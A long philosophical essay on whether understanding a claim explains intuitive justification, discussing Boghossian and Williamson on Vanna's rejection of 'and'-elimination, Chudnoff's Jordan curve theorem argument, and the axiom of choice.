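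Boghossian replies that Vanna may still be disposed to make the inference. A prisoner in handcuffs may be disposed to hit out even though he can't. Likewise, Vanna may find the inference compelling by itself, and refuse to make it only because of her theory. Williamson says much the same about himself. He is inclined to believe the paradoxical principle about sets, but resists because he knows it is false. Peacocke's account of *and* requires people to find the inference compelling by itself, so Vanna's refusal doesn't refute the account.

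Wikforss finds this sort of reply ad hoc, because nothing in Peter's story suggests that he has a hidden disposition to accept that every vixen is a vixen. A defender might say that the disposition belongs to some unconscious part of his mind. According to the seminar handout, this relies on a doubtful assumption about how human reasoning works. Even if the assumption were correct, it would be a fact about human psychology, whereas the constitutive account is about what understanding requires of any possible thinker.

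Williamson also argues that dispositions can fade. After years of refusing to make the inference, Vanna may lose all temptation to make it. Boghossian answers that this could mean two things. She may no longer be disposed to accept the inference all things considered, though she may still find it compelling by itself. Or she may no longer see anything plausible in it, even when she sets her theory aside. Only the second case would be a counterexample, but Boghossian doubts that she would then still have our concept *and*.

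Boghossian's doubt is easiest to understand by imagining what Vanna would tell other people. She might say she sees why they are tempted to infer that Mary ate the apple from the fact that Mary ate the apple and the pear, but that such inferences fail in quantum mechanics. In that case, she seems to disagree with them about *and*. If she says she has no idea why anyone would find the inference compelling, apart from social indoctrination, it is much less clear that they are talking about the same thing. We would not say that a child who refused the inference for no reason understands "and". Boghossian sees no reason to treat Vanna differently if her theory no longer plays any part in her refusal.

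Being an expert doesn't prevent someone from changing concepts. Before Einstein, people thought two events either happened at the same time or did not. In his theory of relativity, they happen at the same time only relative to a frame of reference. Boghossian thinks the word "simultaneous" therefore came to express a different concept, and that saying so is no insult to Einstein.

Boghossian and Williamson had already argued about a similar character, Simon. Boghossian's *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic* (2010) denies that Simon is an intelligible counterexample for "and". Williamson's *Reply to Boghossian on the A Priori and the Analytic* explains how a thinker could be competent with "and" while refusing to treat the inference as logically valid.

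### Williamson's rejoinders

Williamson thinks Vanna is very unlike the child. She remembers accepting the inference and what that was like. She expects other people to accept it, and she can discuss it with them fluently and explain why she thinks they are wrong. She feels like someone who has broken free of a common fallacy, or of the prejudices of the bigoted community she grew up in.

Boghossian replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether Vanna is still thinking about the same inference. Her ability to predict what other people will accept doesn't settle this, since a British visitor to America can learn what Americans mean by "pants" and still use the word differently. But the visitor knows he is using the word differently, whereas Vanna means to use "and" as everyone else does and believes she disagrees with them. This is some evidence that she still has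 the concept, though people can be wrong about what they mean.

In a later chapter, *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), Williamson compares Vanna to a beginner in mathematics who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake. For example, beginners often want to say that the square of a + b is a² + b², and the temptation goes away with practice. This shows that people can lose even an immediate attraction to a claim. But nobody thinks that being tempted by this mistake is part of understanding squares, so the comparison doesn't show that someone could stop being attracted to the inference from "A and B" to A and still have the concept *and*.

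Williamson appeals to the linguistic community to explain why people like Vanna still understand their words. On his account, a word's meaning depends on a shared practice, and a person with odd opinions can still use the word in its public sense if their use is connected closely enough with other people's. Someone fails to understand a word if they have no contact with the practice of using it, or too little to take part fluently. Vanna talks to other people about "and" with no difficulty, so by this standard she understands it.

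Burge also thinks that when a man says he has arthritis in his thigh, the community fixes what he means by "arthritis". But Burge says the man understands the word only incompletely, whereas Williamson says his experts understand their words as fully as anyone can. This difference matters because Boghossian's view applies only to people with full mastery of a concept. If Vanna understood "and" only incompletely, like Burge's patient, she would share its public meaning but would not be a counterexample to Boghossian's view.

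Wikforss agrees with Williamson that an isolated disagreement like Peter's is no sign of misunderstanding, but she doubts that contact with a community can explain what understanding is. Williamson accepts that two people can have the same concept without ever having had any contact. Contact with other speakers also isn't enough unless it includes understanding what they say, and understanding is what Williamson's account needs to explain. This objection to his explanation may still leave his examples convincing.

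Paolo Casalegno imagines a woman whose disability prevents her from making any inferences, but who can look at a scene and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. It seems natural to say that she understands "and", although she cannot infer from her report that the box is red. Boghossian replies that she lacks full mastery of the concept, and that it is hard to see how describing scenes could show that someone understands "if". Besides, the example suggests only that a different ability, using "and" correctly to describe what one sees, might be enough for understanding it, and that is still a requirement on anyone who has the concept.

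### How evidence can be hidden

Competent dissent threatens the basis account less directly, because on that account understanding a claim gives people a ground for believing it but doesn't require them to accept it. Its defenders still have to explain why only one of two people believes a claim when both understand it equally well, and so apparently have the same ground for believing it.

Boghossian compares this to seeing a fox in New York. Suppose someone sees an animal that looks exactly like a fox but is convinced that New York has no foxes, only a local breed of dog that looks like them. The animal's appearance is good evidence that it is a fox, but the person ignores this evidence because of a false belief. In the same way, an expert's understanding might give her a justification that she can't appreciate because of her theory.

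Williamson objects that for some experts the justification is "out of reach, not just out of sight". If Vanna has lost all temptation to accept a claim, there may be no series of steps, each convincing to her, that would lead her to it. Boghossian replies that this objection relies on the earlier argument, which he rejects, that she could lose the temptation while keeping the concept.

But the basis account can't depend entirely on that answer, because it covers claims that people can understand without being disposed to accept them. The fox still looks like a fox to the person who thinks it is a dog, so they can use that evidence once they give up their false belief. The comparison works well for a philosopher who feels that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's story about the coins but insists that he has it because she accepts the justified true belief theory. It works less well for a philosopher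 who understands the story and has never felt that Smith lacks knowledge.

Williamson also asks what "understanding" means in the claim that people know "Every vixen is a vixen" is true solely because they understand it. If it means what everyone who understands the sentence has in common, then Peter and Stephen have it too, and they don't know that the sentence is true. If it means everything that makes up a particular person's understanding, it presumably includes her ability to reason logically. Williamson thinks the sentence would then be no different from any other, because knowing that any sentence is true requires understanding it and using whatever abilities are needed to judge it.

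Supporters of the view can reply that some abilities need more information than others. People can work out from their concepts alone that every vixen is a vixen, but they need more information to find out whether all vixens are cunning.

Williamson doubts that the distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge is important. Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, discusses Williamson's example of Norman, who learned the words "red" and "crimson" separately by looking at samples. When someone first asks Norman whether all crimson things are red, he imagines something crimson and recognises that it is red. He has also learned to recognise recent volumes of *Who's Who*, a British reference book. When asked whether they are all red, he imagines one and recognises that it is red. Philosophers would usually call his knowledge about crimson a priori and his knowledge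 about the books empirical, but Williamson thinks Norman uses the same skill in both cases.

Wright doubts that people recognise that crimson things are red by imagining a sample. The information Norman uses also seems different, because nothing in the concept of a volume of *Who's Who* determines the colour of its cover. He must be relying on what he learned from the volumes he has seen.

### What is left of the view

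The constitutive account can be defended if it covers only a few elementary inferences and requires people only to find them compelling in themselves, not to accept them. But it then implies that anyone who no longer finds them at all compelling has lost the concept. This may be right for *and*, but it is much less plausible for *know*, since philosophers who deny that knowledge requires belief seem to understand the word perfectly well.

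Even when accepting a claim is part of understanding a word, the claim may be false. For example, understanding "true" seems to involve accepting that "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. But if L is the sentence "L is not true", then L is true exactly when L is not true, which is a contradiction. Wikforss cites Matti Eklund's view that competence with words such as "true" disposes people to accept some falsehoods. Supporters of the constitutive account therefore still need to explain why the disposition to make an inference justifies making it. In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch argue that facts about meaning and concept possession cannot be the fundamental explanation of why we are justified in using modus ponens.

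Wright thinks that understanding a concept means knowing how to use it properly, which doesn't require any disposition to use it. For example, people can know how others use "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans, while refusing to use it themselves. Wright thinks that speakers should follow the rules for their words unless they have a reason not to, so someone who infers A from "A and B" is not being irresponsible. He admits that this doesn't show that the inference gives them a reason to believe A. He also reports Boghossian's suggestion that logical concepts may be more closely tied to practice than other concepts.

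On Wikforss's view, someone has to accept enough of what others accept about vixens to have the concept, but they could reject any one of those claims. This fits Williamson's examples well, but it doesn't explain how understanding could justify a particular belief. Boghossian faces a similar problem when he allows that there may be several ways to master a concept. Williamson points out that if people only have to accept one of several claims, this doesn't make any one of them a priori. Boghossian's solution is that a claim can be a priori for the people who mastered the concept by accepting it. The drawback is that the same claim could be a priori for one person and not for another who understands it just as well.

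The basis account fares better, at least in the form that Chudnoff tests. The Conditional only restricts where a justifying intuition can come from. It doesn't imply that everyone who understands the proposition will have the intuition, so experts who lack it are not counterexamples. But supporters then have to accept that two people can understand a proposition equally well while only one has an intuition that justifies believing it. Even if her intuition comes from her understanding alone, understanding was not enough to give the other person the same justification.

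## Does the Jordan curve theorem show that intuition goes beyond understanding?

Chudnoff's main counterexample to the understanding-based view is the intuition that the Jordan curve theorem is true. According to the theorem, a closed curve in the plane that never crosses itself divides the rest of the plane into exactly two regions, an inside and an outside. Most people find this obvious after a moment's thought, but it is very hard to prove. Chudnoff argues that this intuition justifies their belief in the theorem, and that it is hard to see how a reliable process could have produced the intuition from their concepts alone.

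### What the theorem states

If a dot moves around the plane for one minute without jumping, finishes where it started, and is otherwise never in the same place twice, the path it traces is a simple closed curve. Mathematicians define such a curve as the image of a circle under a continuous one-to-one function, which sends each point of the circle to its own point in the plane without tearing the circle. Squares and the outlines of hands are simple closed curves, but a figure eight is not, because it crosses itself.

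Two points are in the same region if a continuous path can join them without touching the curve. The full theorem, as stated in Brodie's *Jordan Curve Theorem, Proof*, is that there are exactly two regions, one bounded and one unbounded, and that the curve is the boundary of both.

The theorem depends on the curve being in a plane. On a torus, a surface shaped like a ring doughnut, a simple closed curve can leave the rest of the surface in one piece. If someone draws a loop around the tube, like a ring on a finger, an ant on one side of the loop can reach the other side by walking the long way round the doughnut. Brodie points out that the theorem also fails on a Möbius strip, a band of paper with a half twist. He adds that nobody can tell which side of a curve is the inside by looking at only a small part of it.

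### Counting crossings

A short argument proves half of the theorem for polygons, which are simple closed curves made of finitely many straight edges. A point is inside the polygon if a ray drawn straight down from it crosses the polygon an odd number of times, and outside if the number is even.

One example is the U-shaped polygon with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 4), (4, 4), (4, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 4).

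| Point | Edges the ray crosses | Count | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), in the left arm | bottom edge | 1 | inside |
| (3, 1), in the base | bottom edge | 1 | inside |
| (3, 3), in the notch | floor of the notch, bottom edge | 2 | outside |
| (1, 5), above the left arm | top of the left arm, bottom edge | 2 | outside |
| (7, 2), to the right of the U | none | 0 | outside |

If a point moves without touching the polygon, its count can change only by an even number. For instance, the count goes from 0 to 2 as a point moves right from (−1, 5) to (1, 5). Hales (2007) explains why this is true in general in *Jordan's Proof of the Jordan Curve Theorem*. Suppose the point moves slightly sideways. The part of the polygon below it, between its old ray and its new one, consists of pieces with two ends each, and every end is on one of the two rays. The two counts therefore add up to an even number,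 so they are both odd or both even. If a ray hits a corner, we can shift it slightly to either side and get the same answer.

The point (3, 1) has an odd count and (3, 3) has an even one, so every path between them touches the polygon. Points of both kinds exist for every polygon, so every polygon divides the plane into at least two regions.

A different argument, which Hales describes in *The Jordan Curve Theorem, Formally and Informally*, shows that there are no more than two regions. It uses a small disc that a single edge of the polygon cuts in half. A person starting at any point off the polygon could walk up to it, stop just short of it, and follow it round until they reached the disc. They would arrive in one half of the disc or the other, so there are at most two regions.

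These arguments don't work for every simple closed curve. Ross and Ross (2011) explain in *The Jordan curve theorem is non-trivial* that some curves are jagged at every point, however closely one looks. A ray may cross such a curve infinitely many times, and then the count is neither odd nor even. Some simple closed curves are so crinkled that the curve itself, not just the region inside it, has positive area.

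Proofs of the general theorem have to avoid this problem. The one Hales used, by Carsten Thomassen, relies on a children's puzzle about joining each of three houses to each of three utility plants with paths that never cross. A simple closed curve that broke the theorem would provide a way to solve the puzzle. That solution could then be redrawn with finitely many horizontal and vertical steps, but the theorem for polygons shows that no such drawing is possible.

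### From Jordan to machine-checked proofs

Bernard Bolzano saw in the nineteenth century that the theorem needed a proof, and Camille Jordan published one in 1887. In 1905 Oswald Veblen complained that Jordan had assumed the theorem for polygons and had left out details in the rest of the proof. Most later writers have called Veblen's own proof the first correct one. lean-eval's *Jordan curve theorem*, a page that sets the theorem as a challenge for computer proof, still describes Jordan's proof as "famously gap-laden".

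Hales read Jordan's proof looking for the error, which he wanted to mention in his own paper, and found nothing objectionable. He then contacted several authors who had criticised Jordan, and each admitted having no direct knowledge of an error. Jordan did omit the proof of the theorem for polygons, but Hales shows that Jordan's argument needs only the much easier fact about odd and even counts.

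Mathematicians who rejected Jordan's proof still seem to have believed the theorem, so before Veblen, something other than a proof they accepted must have convinced them.

In January 2005 Hales completed a proof of the Jordan curve theorem in HOL Light, a computer system that checks every logical step back to the axioms. The proof has 138 definitions, 1,381 lemmas and over 44,000 proof steps, in 59,000 lines of code. The computer expands these steps into about 20 million primitive logical inferences. A team using another system, Mizar, started on the theorem in 1991 and finished in September 2005.

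There are now several more machine-checked proofs. Guilloud, Gambhir and Chassot (2026) report in *Reformalization of the Jordan Curve Theorem* that they converted the Mizar proof into the proof assistant Lean, and the HOL Light proof into both Lean and another proof assistant, Agda. Reservoir's *jordan_pick*, a Lean project, starts from Brouwer's fixed point theorem and doesn't use the Jordan curve theorem for polygons. Brouwer's theorem implies that if someone continuously rearranges the points of a disc within the disc, at least one point ends up where it began.

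### Chudnoff's dilemma

Chudnoff imagines a typical person, Albert, who has the intuition that the theorem is true. Chudnoff then looks for a process that could have produced this intuition from Albert's concepts.

Albert might have pictured a curve. Suppose his concept of a simple closed curve consists of the information that such curves look like circles or deformed circles. He imagines a curve that he takes to be typical, sees that it has an inside and an outside, and concludes that every simple closed curve does. This explanation is psychologically plausible, and it requires only what is in his concepts.

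But Chudnoff thinks it is unreliable, because the curves people can picture are a special class. For example, picturing curves also suggests that every continuous curve has a definite direction at most of its points, but mathematicians have found continuous curves that have no direction at any point. One could reply that the process is reliable as long as Albert applies it only to well-behaved curves, but Chudnoff answers that psychology offers no natural way to draw that line.

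Alternatively, Albert might have deduced the theorem. Chudnoff generously supposes that Albert's mind contains rigorous definitions of all the relevant concepts. These definitions imply the theorem, so deducing it from them would be reliable. But Albert would have to make the deduction unconsciously in a few moments, and Chudnoff cites Hales's figure of 20 million inferences for it. Even if Albert unconsciously had a mathematician's creativity and knowledge of advanced topology, the proof would still fill several pages of dense symbols.

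So picturing is quick but unreliable, and deduction, though reliable, takes far too long. Chudnoff admits that he has not considered every possible process. He also notes that the theorem is only the most famous of many claims about curves that are obvious but hard to prove.

An objector might point to savants who can solve some mathematical problems as fast as a calculator. Whether they do this by performing an enormous number of simple steps very quickly or in some other way, perhaps Albert does the same.

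Chudnoff replies that savants probably don't perform so many steps. There is evidence that their abilities depend partly on representing problems in unusual ways that make them easier, which most people can't do. If savants use some other process, it may be reliable, but that doesn't show that it draws only on their concepts. It might work more like perception and give them information that their concepts don't contain.

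Calculation with an imaginary abacus is a better understood case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015) describes experiments in which trained abacus users added numbers in their heads and answered questions about the positions the beads would pass through. The later a position came in the sequence, the longer they took to answer. They also made mistakes typical of people using a real abacus, which Americans without this training did not make.

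This supports Chudnoff's reply. The users are fast because they have learned a method with few steps, and rows of beads are not part of the concept of addition. Ordinary arithmetic also has short methods that anyone can learn, but nobody has found a similarly short method for proving the Jordan curve theorem.

### Is the deduction really so long?

The length of a formal proof depends heavily on the system, so the figure of 20 million is less impressive than it looks. Hales reports that writing out the number 1 in full takes over four trillion symbols in the system of the French group Bourbaki. Nobody would infer from this that people can't know that 1 + 1 = 2 by understanding it. The relevant measure is how many steps a person would need, starting from the concepts they have.

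Much of Hales's proof spells out things that people see at a glance. He needed to show, for example, that a small square can move from one edge of a polygon to the next without crossing it. He used the symmetry of the plane to reduce this to three cases. Justifying the words "up to symmetry" took nearly a hundred lemmas and about 6% of the proof. He also says geometrical intuition guides the proof so strongly that someone could present all of it as a series of pictures.

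A supporter of the understanding-based view might therefore suggest that Albert's unconscious reasoning takes a few large steps rather than millions of small ones. But at least one of those steps is hard to grasp immediately. The proof relies on the fact that a curve with two loose ends never divides the plane, which Hales calls perhaps its most important technical point. This fact may seem obvious too, but then we have to ask the same question about where that intuition comes from.

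Another possible shortcut, approximating the curve with polygons, leaves a gap. Any simple closed curve is the limit of a sequence of polygons that fit it more and more closely. Every polygon has an inside, but the limit of a sequence of polygons may not. For example, take rectangles that are all one metre wide but get thinner and thinner. Their limit is a line segment, which has no inside. The segment isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because a dot tracing the limit would go along the segment and back, visiting the same places twice. So a proof by this route has to use the fact that the curve never meets itself to show that the inside doesn't disappear, and this step takes up much of Jordan's proof.

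So Chudnoff's conclusion about deduction still holds, although the number he cites exaggerates the difficulty. The best evidence is that mathematicians have tried several approaches to the theorem over well over a century, and even their shortest proofs need ideas Albert has never heard of.

### Does the intuition cover every curve?

The case against picturing is harder to assess, because it depends on what Albert finds obvious. He has probably never heard of curves that are jagged at every point. When he says every closed curve has an inside, he may mean only curves that someone could draw.

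Chudnoff thinks Albert's intuition goes further. Descartes observed that people can't clearly picture a thousand-sided figure but can still grasp truths about it. In the same way, Chudnoff says, Albert can't picture the jagged curves, but it is intuitively clear to him that they too divide the plane in two.

Even curves that people can draw provide some support for this. Ross and Ross include drawings of labyrinths made from a single closed line, in which it is hard to tell which parts are inside. A person may be certain that such a drawing has an inside without being able to see whether a given point is in it, so their certainty can't come from seeing how that curve divides the page. But they may be relying on a general belief they formed by looking at simpler curves, in which case the drawing is no evidence that their certainty has a better source.

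The comparison with Descartes's thousand-sided figure is weaker than it seems. That figure differs from a ten-sided one only in having more sides, and the argument from counting crossings works for both. But the argument fails for a curve that, unlike a drawn one, is jagged everywhere. Someone who is confident that the theorem holds for such a curve might be extending a general rule to a case they haven't really considered.

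The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto's work on a related theorem shows how much a picture can leave out. Under this theorem, a continuous function whose graph starts below the horizontal axis and ends above it must equal zero somewhere in between. James Robert Brown claims that a picture is enough to make us certain of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Giaquinto replies that a picture shows only that a visible line has to meet the axis. To reach the theorem, we also have to assume that every continuous function has a graph we could see, and that the function equals zero wherever a visible graph crosses the axis.

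Neither assumption is true in general. Some continuous functions are too jagged to have a visible graph. If we use only fractions, leaving out numbers such as √2, the graph of x² − 2 looks the same and still appears to cross the axis, but no fraction makes x² − 2 equal zero.

The same goes for closed curves. Draw a circle of radius √2 around the origin, and suppose that the plane contains only points whose coordinates are fractions. The horizontal axis then runs from the centre to outside the circle without meeting it, because the point where they would have met, (√2, 0), is missing. A drawing of this plane would look just like a drawing of the ordinary one. So when Albert pictures a curve and sees that nobody could get out without crossing it, his picture leaves out the information about the plane that makes this true. Chudnoff reads Giaquinto, in his book on visual thinking, as sharing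 these doubts about whether picturing can support the Jordan curve theorem.

### Judgements about direction and judgements about regions

Chudnoff's evidence that picturing is unreliable is mostly about the direction of a curve. Someone could object that picturing might still be reliable about the number of regions, just as a person who is bad at judging distances by eye might be good at judging colours. When people picture a closed curve, they might imagine a rubber band and pay attention only to what stays the same as it stretches and bends. Stretching can put corners anywhere, so they would draw no conclusions about direction. But the band always has an inside as long as it doesn't break or cross itself.

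This fits the standard that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests for reasoning from a diagram. It may be enough that a person is alert to features their figure doesn't share with others, and would notice if they were relying on such a feature. They don't always have to check that the figure is typical.

But the story about the rubber band assumes that every simple closed curve is a stretched circle, with the rest of the plane stretched along with it. This is true, but it is the Jordan–Schoenflies theorem, a stronger result than the Jordan curve theorem. Topospaces' *Jordan curve theorem* gives part of this stronger result, that the inside of any simple closed curve has the same basic structure as the inside of a circle. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of machine-checked mathematics, has an entry for the proof of the Jordan–Schoenflies theorem. If Albert's intuition rests on this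 assumption, we have to explain how his concepts could justify something even harder to prove than the Jordan curve theorem.

The assumption also fails in three dimensions. Alexander's horned sphere starts as an ordinary sphere with two horns that curve towards each other. Before they meet, each horn splits into two smaller horns, and the two pairs interlock without touching. The smaller horns then do the same, and so on forever. The result is still a continuous one-to-one image of a sphere. But a loop of string around the base of one horn can never slip off, whereas any loop outside an ordinary sphere can shrink to a point, so no stretching of the surrounding space could turn an ordinary sphere into this one.

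However, ThatsMaths' *simple curves that perplex mathematicians and inspire artists* (2019) notes that the horned sphere still divides space into an inside and an outside. An intuition that it would do so is therefore correct, even though it would be wrong to expect its outside to be like that of an ordinary sphere. This suggests that intuitions about separation might be more reliable than other intuitions about shape.

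The Lakes of Wada are evidence on the other side. Kunizo Yoneyama published this example in 1917 and credited it to his teacher, Takeo Wada. An island in the sea has two lakes, one of blue water and one of green. Workers dig a canal inland from the sea until every point of the remaining land is within a kilometre of seawater. They then dig one from the blue lake until all the remaining land is within half a kilometre of blue water, and one from the green lake until it is all within a quarter of a kilometre of green water. They continue in turn, with ever shorter distances, without letting different waters meet. After infinitely many canals, the remaining land has no width anywhere, and every point of it is on the shore of the sea and of both lakes.

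Most people would think this impossible, because a thin border seems to have only two sides. It seems that a border could touch a third region at a few points, as borders do where three countries meet, but not at every point. The same thought makes it seem obvious that a closed curve creates no more than two regions. The land left between the lakes isn't a simple closed curve, so the example doesn't contradict the Jordan curve theorem. But it shows that picturing borders can mislead people about regions as well as direction.

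Surfaces other than the plane also test people's intuitions about separation. Most people can see that a loop around the tube of a torus doesn't divide the surface, so they aren't assuming that every closed curve has two separate sides. But people usually expect cutting a Möbius strip along the middle to produce two bands, and are surprised to get a single longer one. People seem to judge separation better on surfaces they can easily imagine walking around than on unfamiliar ones.

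### Could the belief rest on experience?

Everybody has seen thousands of closed curves, such as fences, coastlines and chalk circles, and all of them had an inside. Albert may believe the theorem partly because of this experience, even if he isn't aware of drawing on it. If so, his justification is at least partly inductive, like the justification for believing that all vixens are cunning, and it isn't a priori.

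This would explain why mathematicians who rejected Jordan's proof were so sure of his theorem. It would also make the theorem a poor counterexample to the understanding-based view, which is about a priori justification. But experience with fences and chalk lines is good evidence only about similar curves, and gives little support to claims about curves that are jagged at every point.

Picturing something can be a way of using past experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of imagining a cube to count its corners. A person who does this relies on what they learned from seeing cubes, so that experience is indirectly part of their evidence.

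But not every use of imagination works like this. Giaquinto asks us to imagine a square and join the midpoints of its sides, which makes a smaller, tilted square inside it. If we fold the four corners of the big square inwards, they seem to cover the small square exactly. Many people are certain that the fit is exact, though mental images aren't sharp enough to distinguish an exact fit from a very close one. Giaquinto suggests that the image activates things they already believe or are disposed to believe, such as that a square is symmetrical about its diagonal, rather than serving as their evidence. If these beliefs are knowledge and the dispositions are reliable, the resulting belief about the fit can be knowledge too.

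Perhaps picturing a closed curve also activates reliable dispositions that Albert already has. This would answer the complaint that the curves he can picture aren't typical, because his picture would no longer be his evidence. For the square, though, we can state the underlying beliefs and give a short argument from them to the conclusion. Nobody has identified beliefs or dispositions that would lead Albert reliably to the Jordan curve theorem for every curve.

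### Will a suitable process turn up?

A supporter of the understanding-based view might predict that someone will eventually discover a reliable process that uses only Albert's concepts. Chudnoff calls this "a mere promissory note". He doesn't think people should stop looking, but he sees no reason to accept the view until they find one.

Supporters could instead say that understanding the theorem involves more than Chudnoff allows. If fully understanding it included knowing that it was true, there would be no gap between understanding and intuition. But their view was attractive because it explained intuition, which is mysterious, in terms of something ordinary, the grasp of concepts. An understanding that included knowing the theorem was true would be just as mysterious as intuition.

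Chudnoff thinks Bealer, who ties reliable intuitions to determinate understanding, has the same difficulty. Rigorous definitions weren't enough to give Albert a reliable intuition by any plausible process, so his determinate understanding would have to contain even more information. Bealer would then have to explain how Albert got that information. If Albert came to understand the theorem determinately only after seeing that it is true, his understanding would depend on his intuition, not the other way round.

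Another option is to accept that understanding can't explain intuitions about theorems. Ceragioli and Luporini (2023), in *Intuition is not (always) immediate, and this is good news!*, think that to understand some claims, such as the claim that modus ponens is valid, a person must already know that they are true. They contrast these with theorems that seem true but that people can understand without knowing whether they are true. One of their examples is the theorem about continuous functions that Brown and Giaquinto disagree about, and the Jordan curve theorem would presumably belong with it. This classification fits Chudnoff's argument well, but accepting it means giving up the claim that understanding accounts for all intuitive justification.

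### Does the intuition justify the belief?

The pessimistic reply is that Albert's intuition doesn't justify him in believing the theorem. Chudnoff finds this desperate, because the theorem is as obvious as any claim in mathematics, and supporters of the understanding-based view are not sceptics about intuition. He thinks their only motive for being sceptical about this one would be to save their view.

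The fact that mathematicians wanted a proof doesn't support the pessimists. Mathematicians also prove that 1 + 1 = 2, and nobody thinks people need to see the proof to have justification for believing it.

A more moderate reply is that Albert's intuition could justify him in believing that every curve of the kind he can draw or picture has an inside and an outside, but not that every simple closed curve does. There are reasons to think this even if one isn't trying to save the understanding-based view. A drawing can't show the difference between the ordinary plane and one full of gaps, and the Lakes of Wada show that intuitions about borders can fail when infinitely many steps are involved.

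This reply also gives supporters a natural way to limit the process of picturing. Chudnoff objected that psychology gives us no way to confine the process to well-behaved curves. But if Albert's concept of a curve applies only to things that look a certain way, it doesn't cover curves that nobody could see or draw. He would then be generalising only about the curves his concept covers, and picturing a typical example may well be a reliable way to do that.

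Chudnoff could answer that Albert might learn the rigorous definition, find out about jagged curves, and still think it obvious that they have an inside and an outside. Some people probably would, but he gives no evidence about how many. Even if most people did, their confidence might come from what they believed about ordinary curves before learning the definition. For the theorem to be a counterexample, their intuition about the jagged curves must justify a belief by itself, and it is much less obvious that it can do this than that the theorem is true.

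## Do other obvious truths go beyond the concepts in them?

The Jordan curve theorem follows from the definitions of the concepts in it, so a defender of the understanding-based view can hope that someone will find a quicker route from the definitions to the intuition. There is less reason to hope for this with Chudnoff's second counterexample, the axiom of choice, because many people find the axiom obvious even though it doesn't follow from the other standard axioms about sets. Boghossian adds two cases, one about colours and one about morality.

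### The axiom of choice

Suppose a school has three classes, with at least one pupil in each and no pupil in more than one. The school can then form a committee with exactly one pupil from each class. According to the axiom of choice, the same is true of every collection of sets, finite or infinite. If none is empty and no two overlap, there is a set that contains exactly one member of each.

Three classes don't require a special axiom, since the school can pick the pupils one after another. With infinitely many sets, we can sometimes use a rule. In Bertrand Russell's example of infinitely many pairs of shoes, the rule could be to take the left shoe from each pair. But if the two socks in a pair are exactly alike, there is no rule for picking one sock from each of infinitely many pairs. According to the axiom, a set with one sock from each pair exists anyway.

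Chudnoff imagines that Albert is now a student of set theory. Albert knows that assuming every condition determines a set leads to a contradiction. He has learned to think of sets as coming in stages, with the members of a set always coming earlier than the set itself. He has also learned the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, or ZF, which this picture supports. One of them is that for every set there is a set of all its subsets. His teacher writes the axiom of choice on the board and asks whether it is true. Albert thinks about it, and it seems true to him.

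Chudnoff supposes that Albert's concept of a set contains everything that follows from ZF, and nothing more. This is generous, since many theories of concepts would include much less. But Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if ZF is consistent, it implies neither the axiom of choice nor its negation. Gödel described a universe of sets in which ZF and choice are both true. Cohen later showed how ZF could be true and choice false, in a universe with infinitely many pairs that behave like the socks and no set that takes one member from each. So even someone who could deduce everything that follows from ZF could not deduce the axiom of choice from it.

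Albert might instead reason that since the axiom holds for finite collections, it probably holds for infinite ones too. Chudnoff doubts that this analogy would come from understanding the axiom, and he thinks such analogies are notoriously unreliable. For example, the members of a finite set can't be paired off with those of a proper subset, which is a subset that leaves out at least one member. Ten chairs can't be paired off with nine of them. But the natural numbers can be paired off with the even numbers, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. Chudnoff says that every infinite set can be paired off with one of its proper subsets, which mathematicians can prove only with a weak form of the axiom of choice.

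### Does the concept of a set already include choice?

The natural reply is that Albert's concept of a set must contain more than ZF. Chudnoff answers that supporters of the view need a stronger claim, that nobody whose concept contained only ZF could get justification for the axiom of choice from intuition. He finds it easy to imagine someone who could, and he thinks such people existed in the early twentieth century, when mathematicians had good reason to accept ZF and some went on to accept choice because it was intuitively plausible.

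However, Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom of choice in 1904 and included it in his first published list of axioms for set theory four years later. The picture of sets as coming in stages became standard only decades after that. Chudnoff allows that he may have misunderstood the history, but says that supporters need a reason to think he did, and that reason can't depend on their own view.

Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, offers such a reason, though he isn't defending the understanding-based view. A function from one set to another assigns to each member of the first set a member of the second. Levy thinks of an arbitrary function as a collection of independent choices, one for each member of the first set, that need not follow any rule. If functions are like this, then some function assigns to each pair of socks a sock from that pair, so the axiom of choice is part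 of the idea of an arbitrary function, not an extra assumption. He quotes several writers who agree, including Shaughan Lavine, who says the axiom "really is inherent in the notion of an arbitrary function".

Under the ZF axioms, every set has a set of all its subsets, but the axioms don't fully determine what "all" covers. Someone who takes it to cover every possible way of dividing the members into two groups will say that Cohen's universe leaves some sets out. Albert may have understood "all subsets" this way from the start, in which case his concept contains more than the axioms his teacher wrote down.

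Levy also argues that people cannot keep the rest of set theory and drop choice. Anyone who doubts choice, he says, should also doubt that third-order arithmetic is consistent. This theory covers numbers, sets of numbers and sets of those sets, and is far weaker than ZF. He thinks that only the intuition of an arbitrary function gives us good reason to believe the theory is consistent, and that this intuition also commits us to choice. His argument depends on ruling out inductive evidence, such as the fact that many clever people have used the theory for years without finding a contradiction. Someone who accepts such evidence, as Albert could, can trust ZF without any view about arbitrary functions.

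A sceptic who understands the phrase "every possible way of dividing the members" can still ask whether taking one sock from each of infinitely many pairs is a possible way, since no rule determines which sock to take. Answering yes means accepting the axiom. Levy himself calls the idea of infinitely many independent choices an intuition and treats its reliability as a further question. He finds the intuition strong enough to accept, but admits some ambivalence.

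Bealer's notion of determinate understanding also puts more into Albert's concept. Chudnoff replies, as he does about the Jordan curve theorem, that a richer understanding would itself need explaining. Albert learned the ZF axioms from his teacher, but nobody taught him whatever else he would need to reach the axiom of choice. A supporter of Bealer could say that Albert picked up the idea of an arbitrary collection from everyday life, where people group things for no reason. But everyday collections are finite, so this doesn't explain how he came to understand infinitely many choices.

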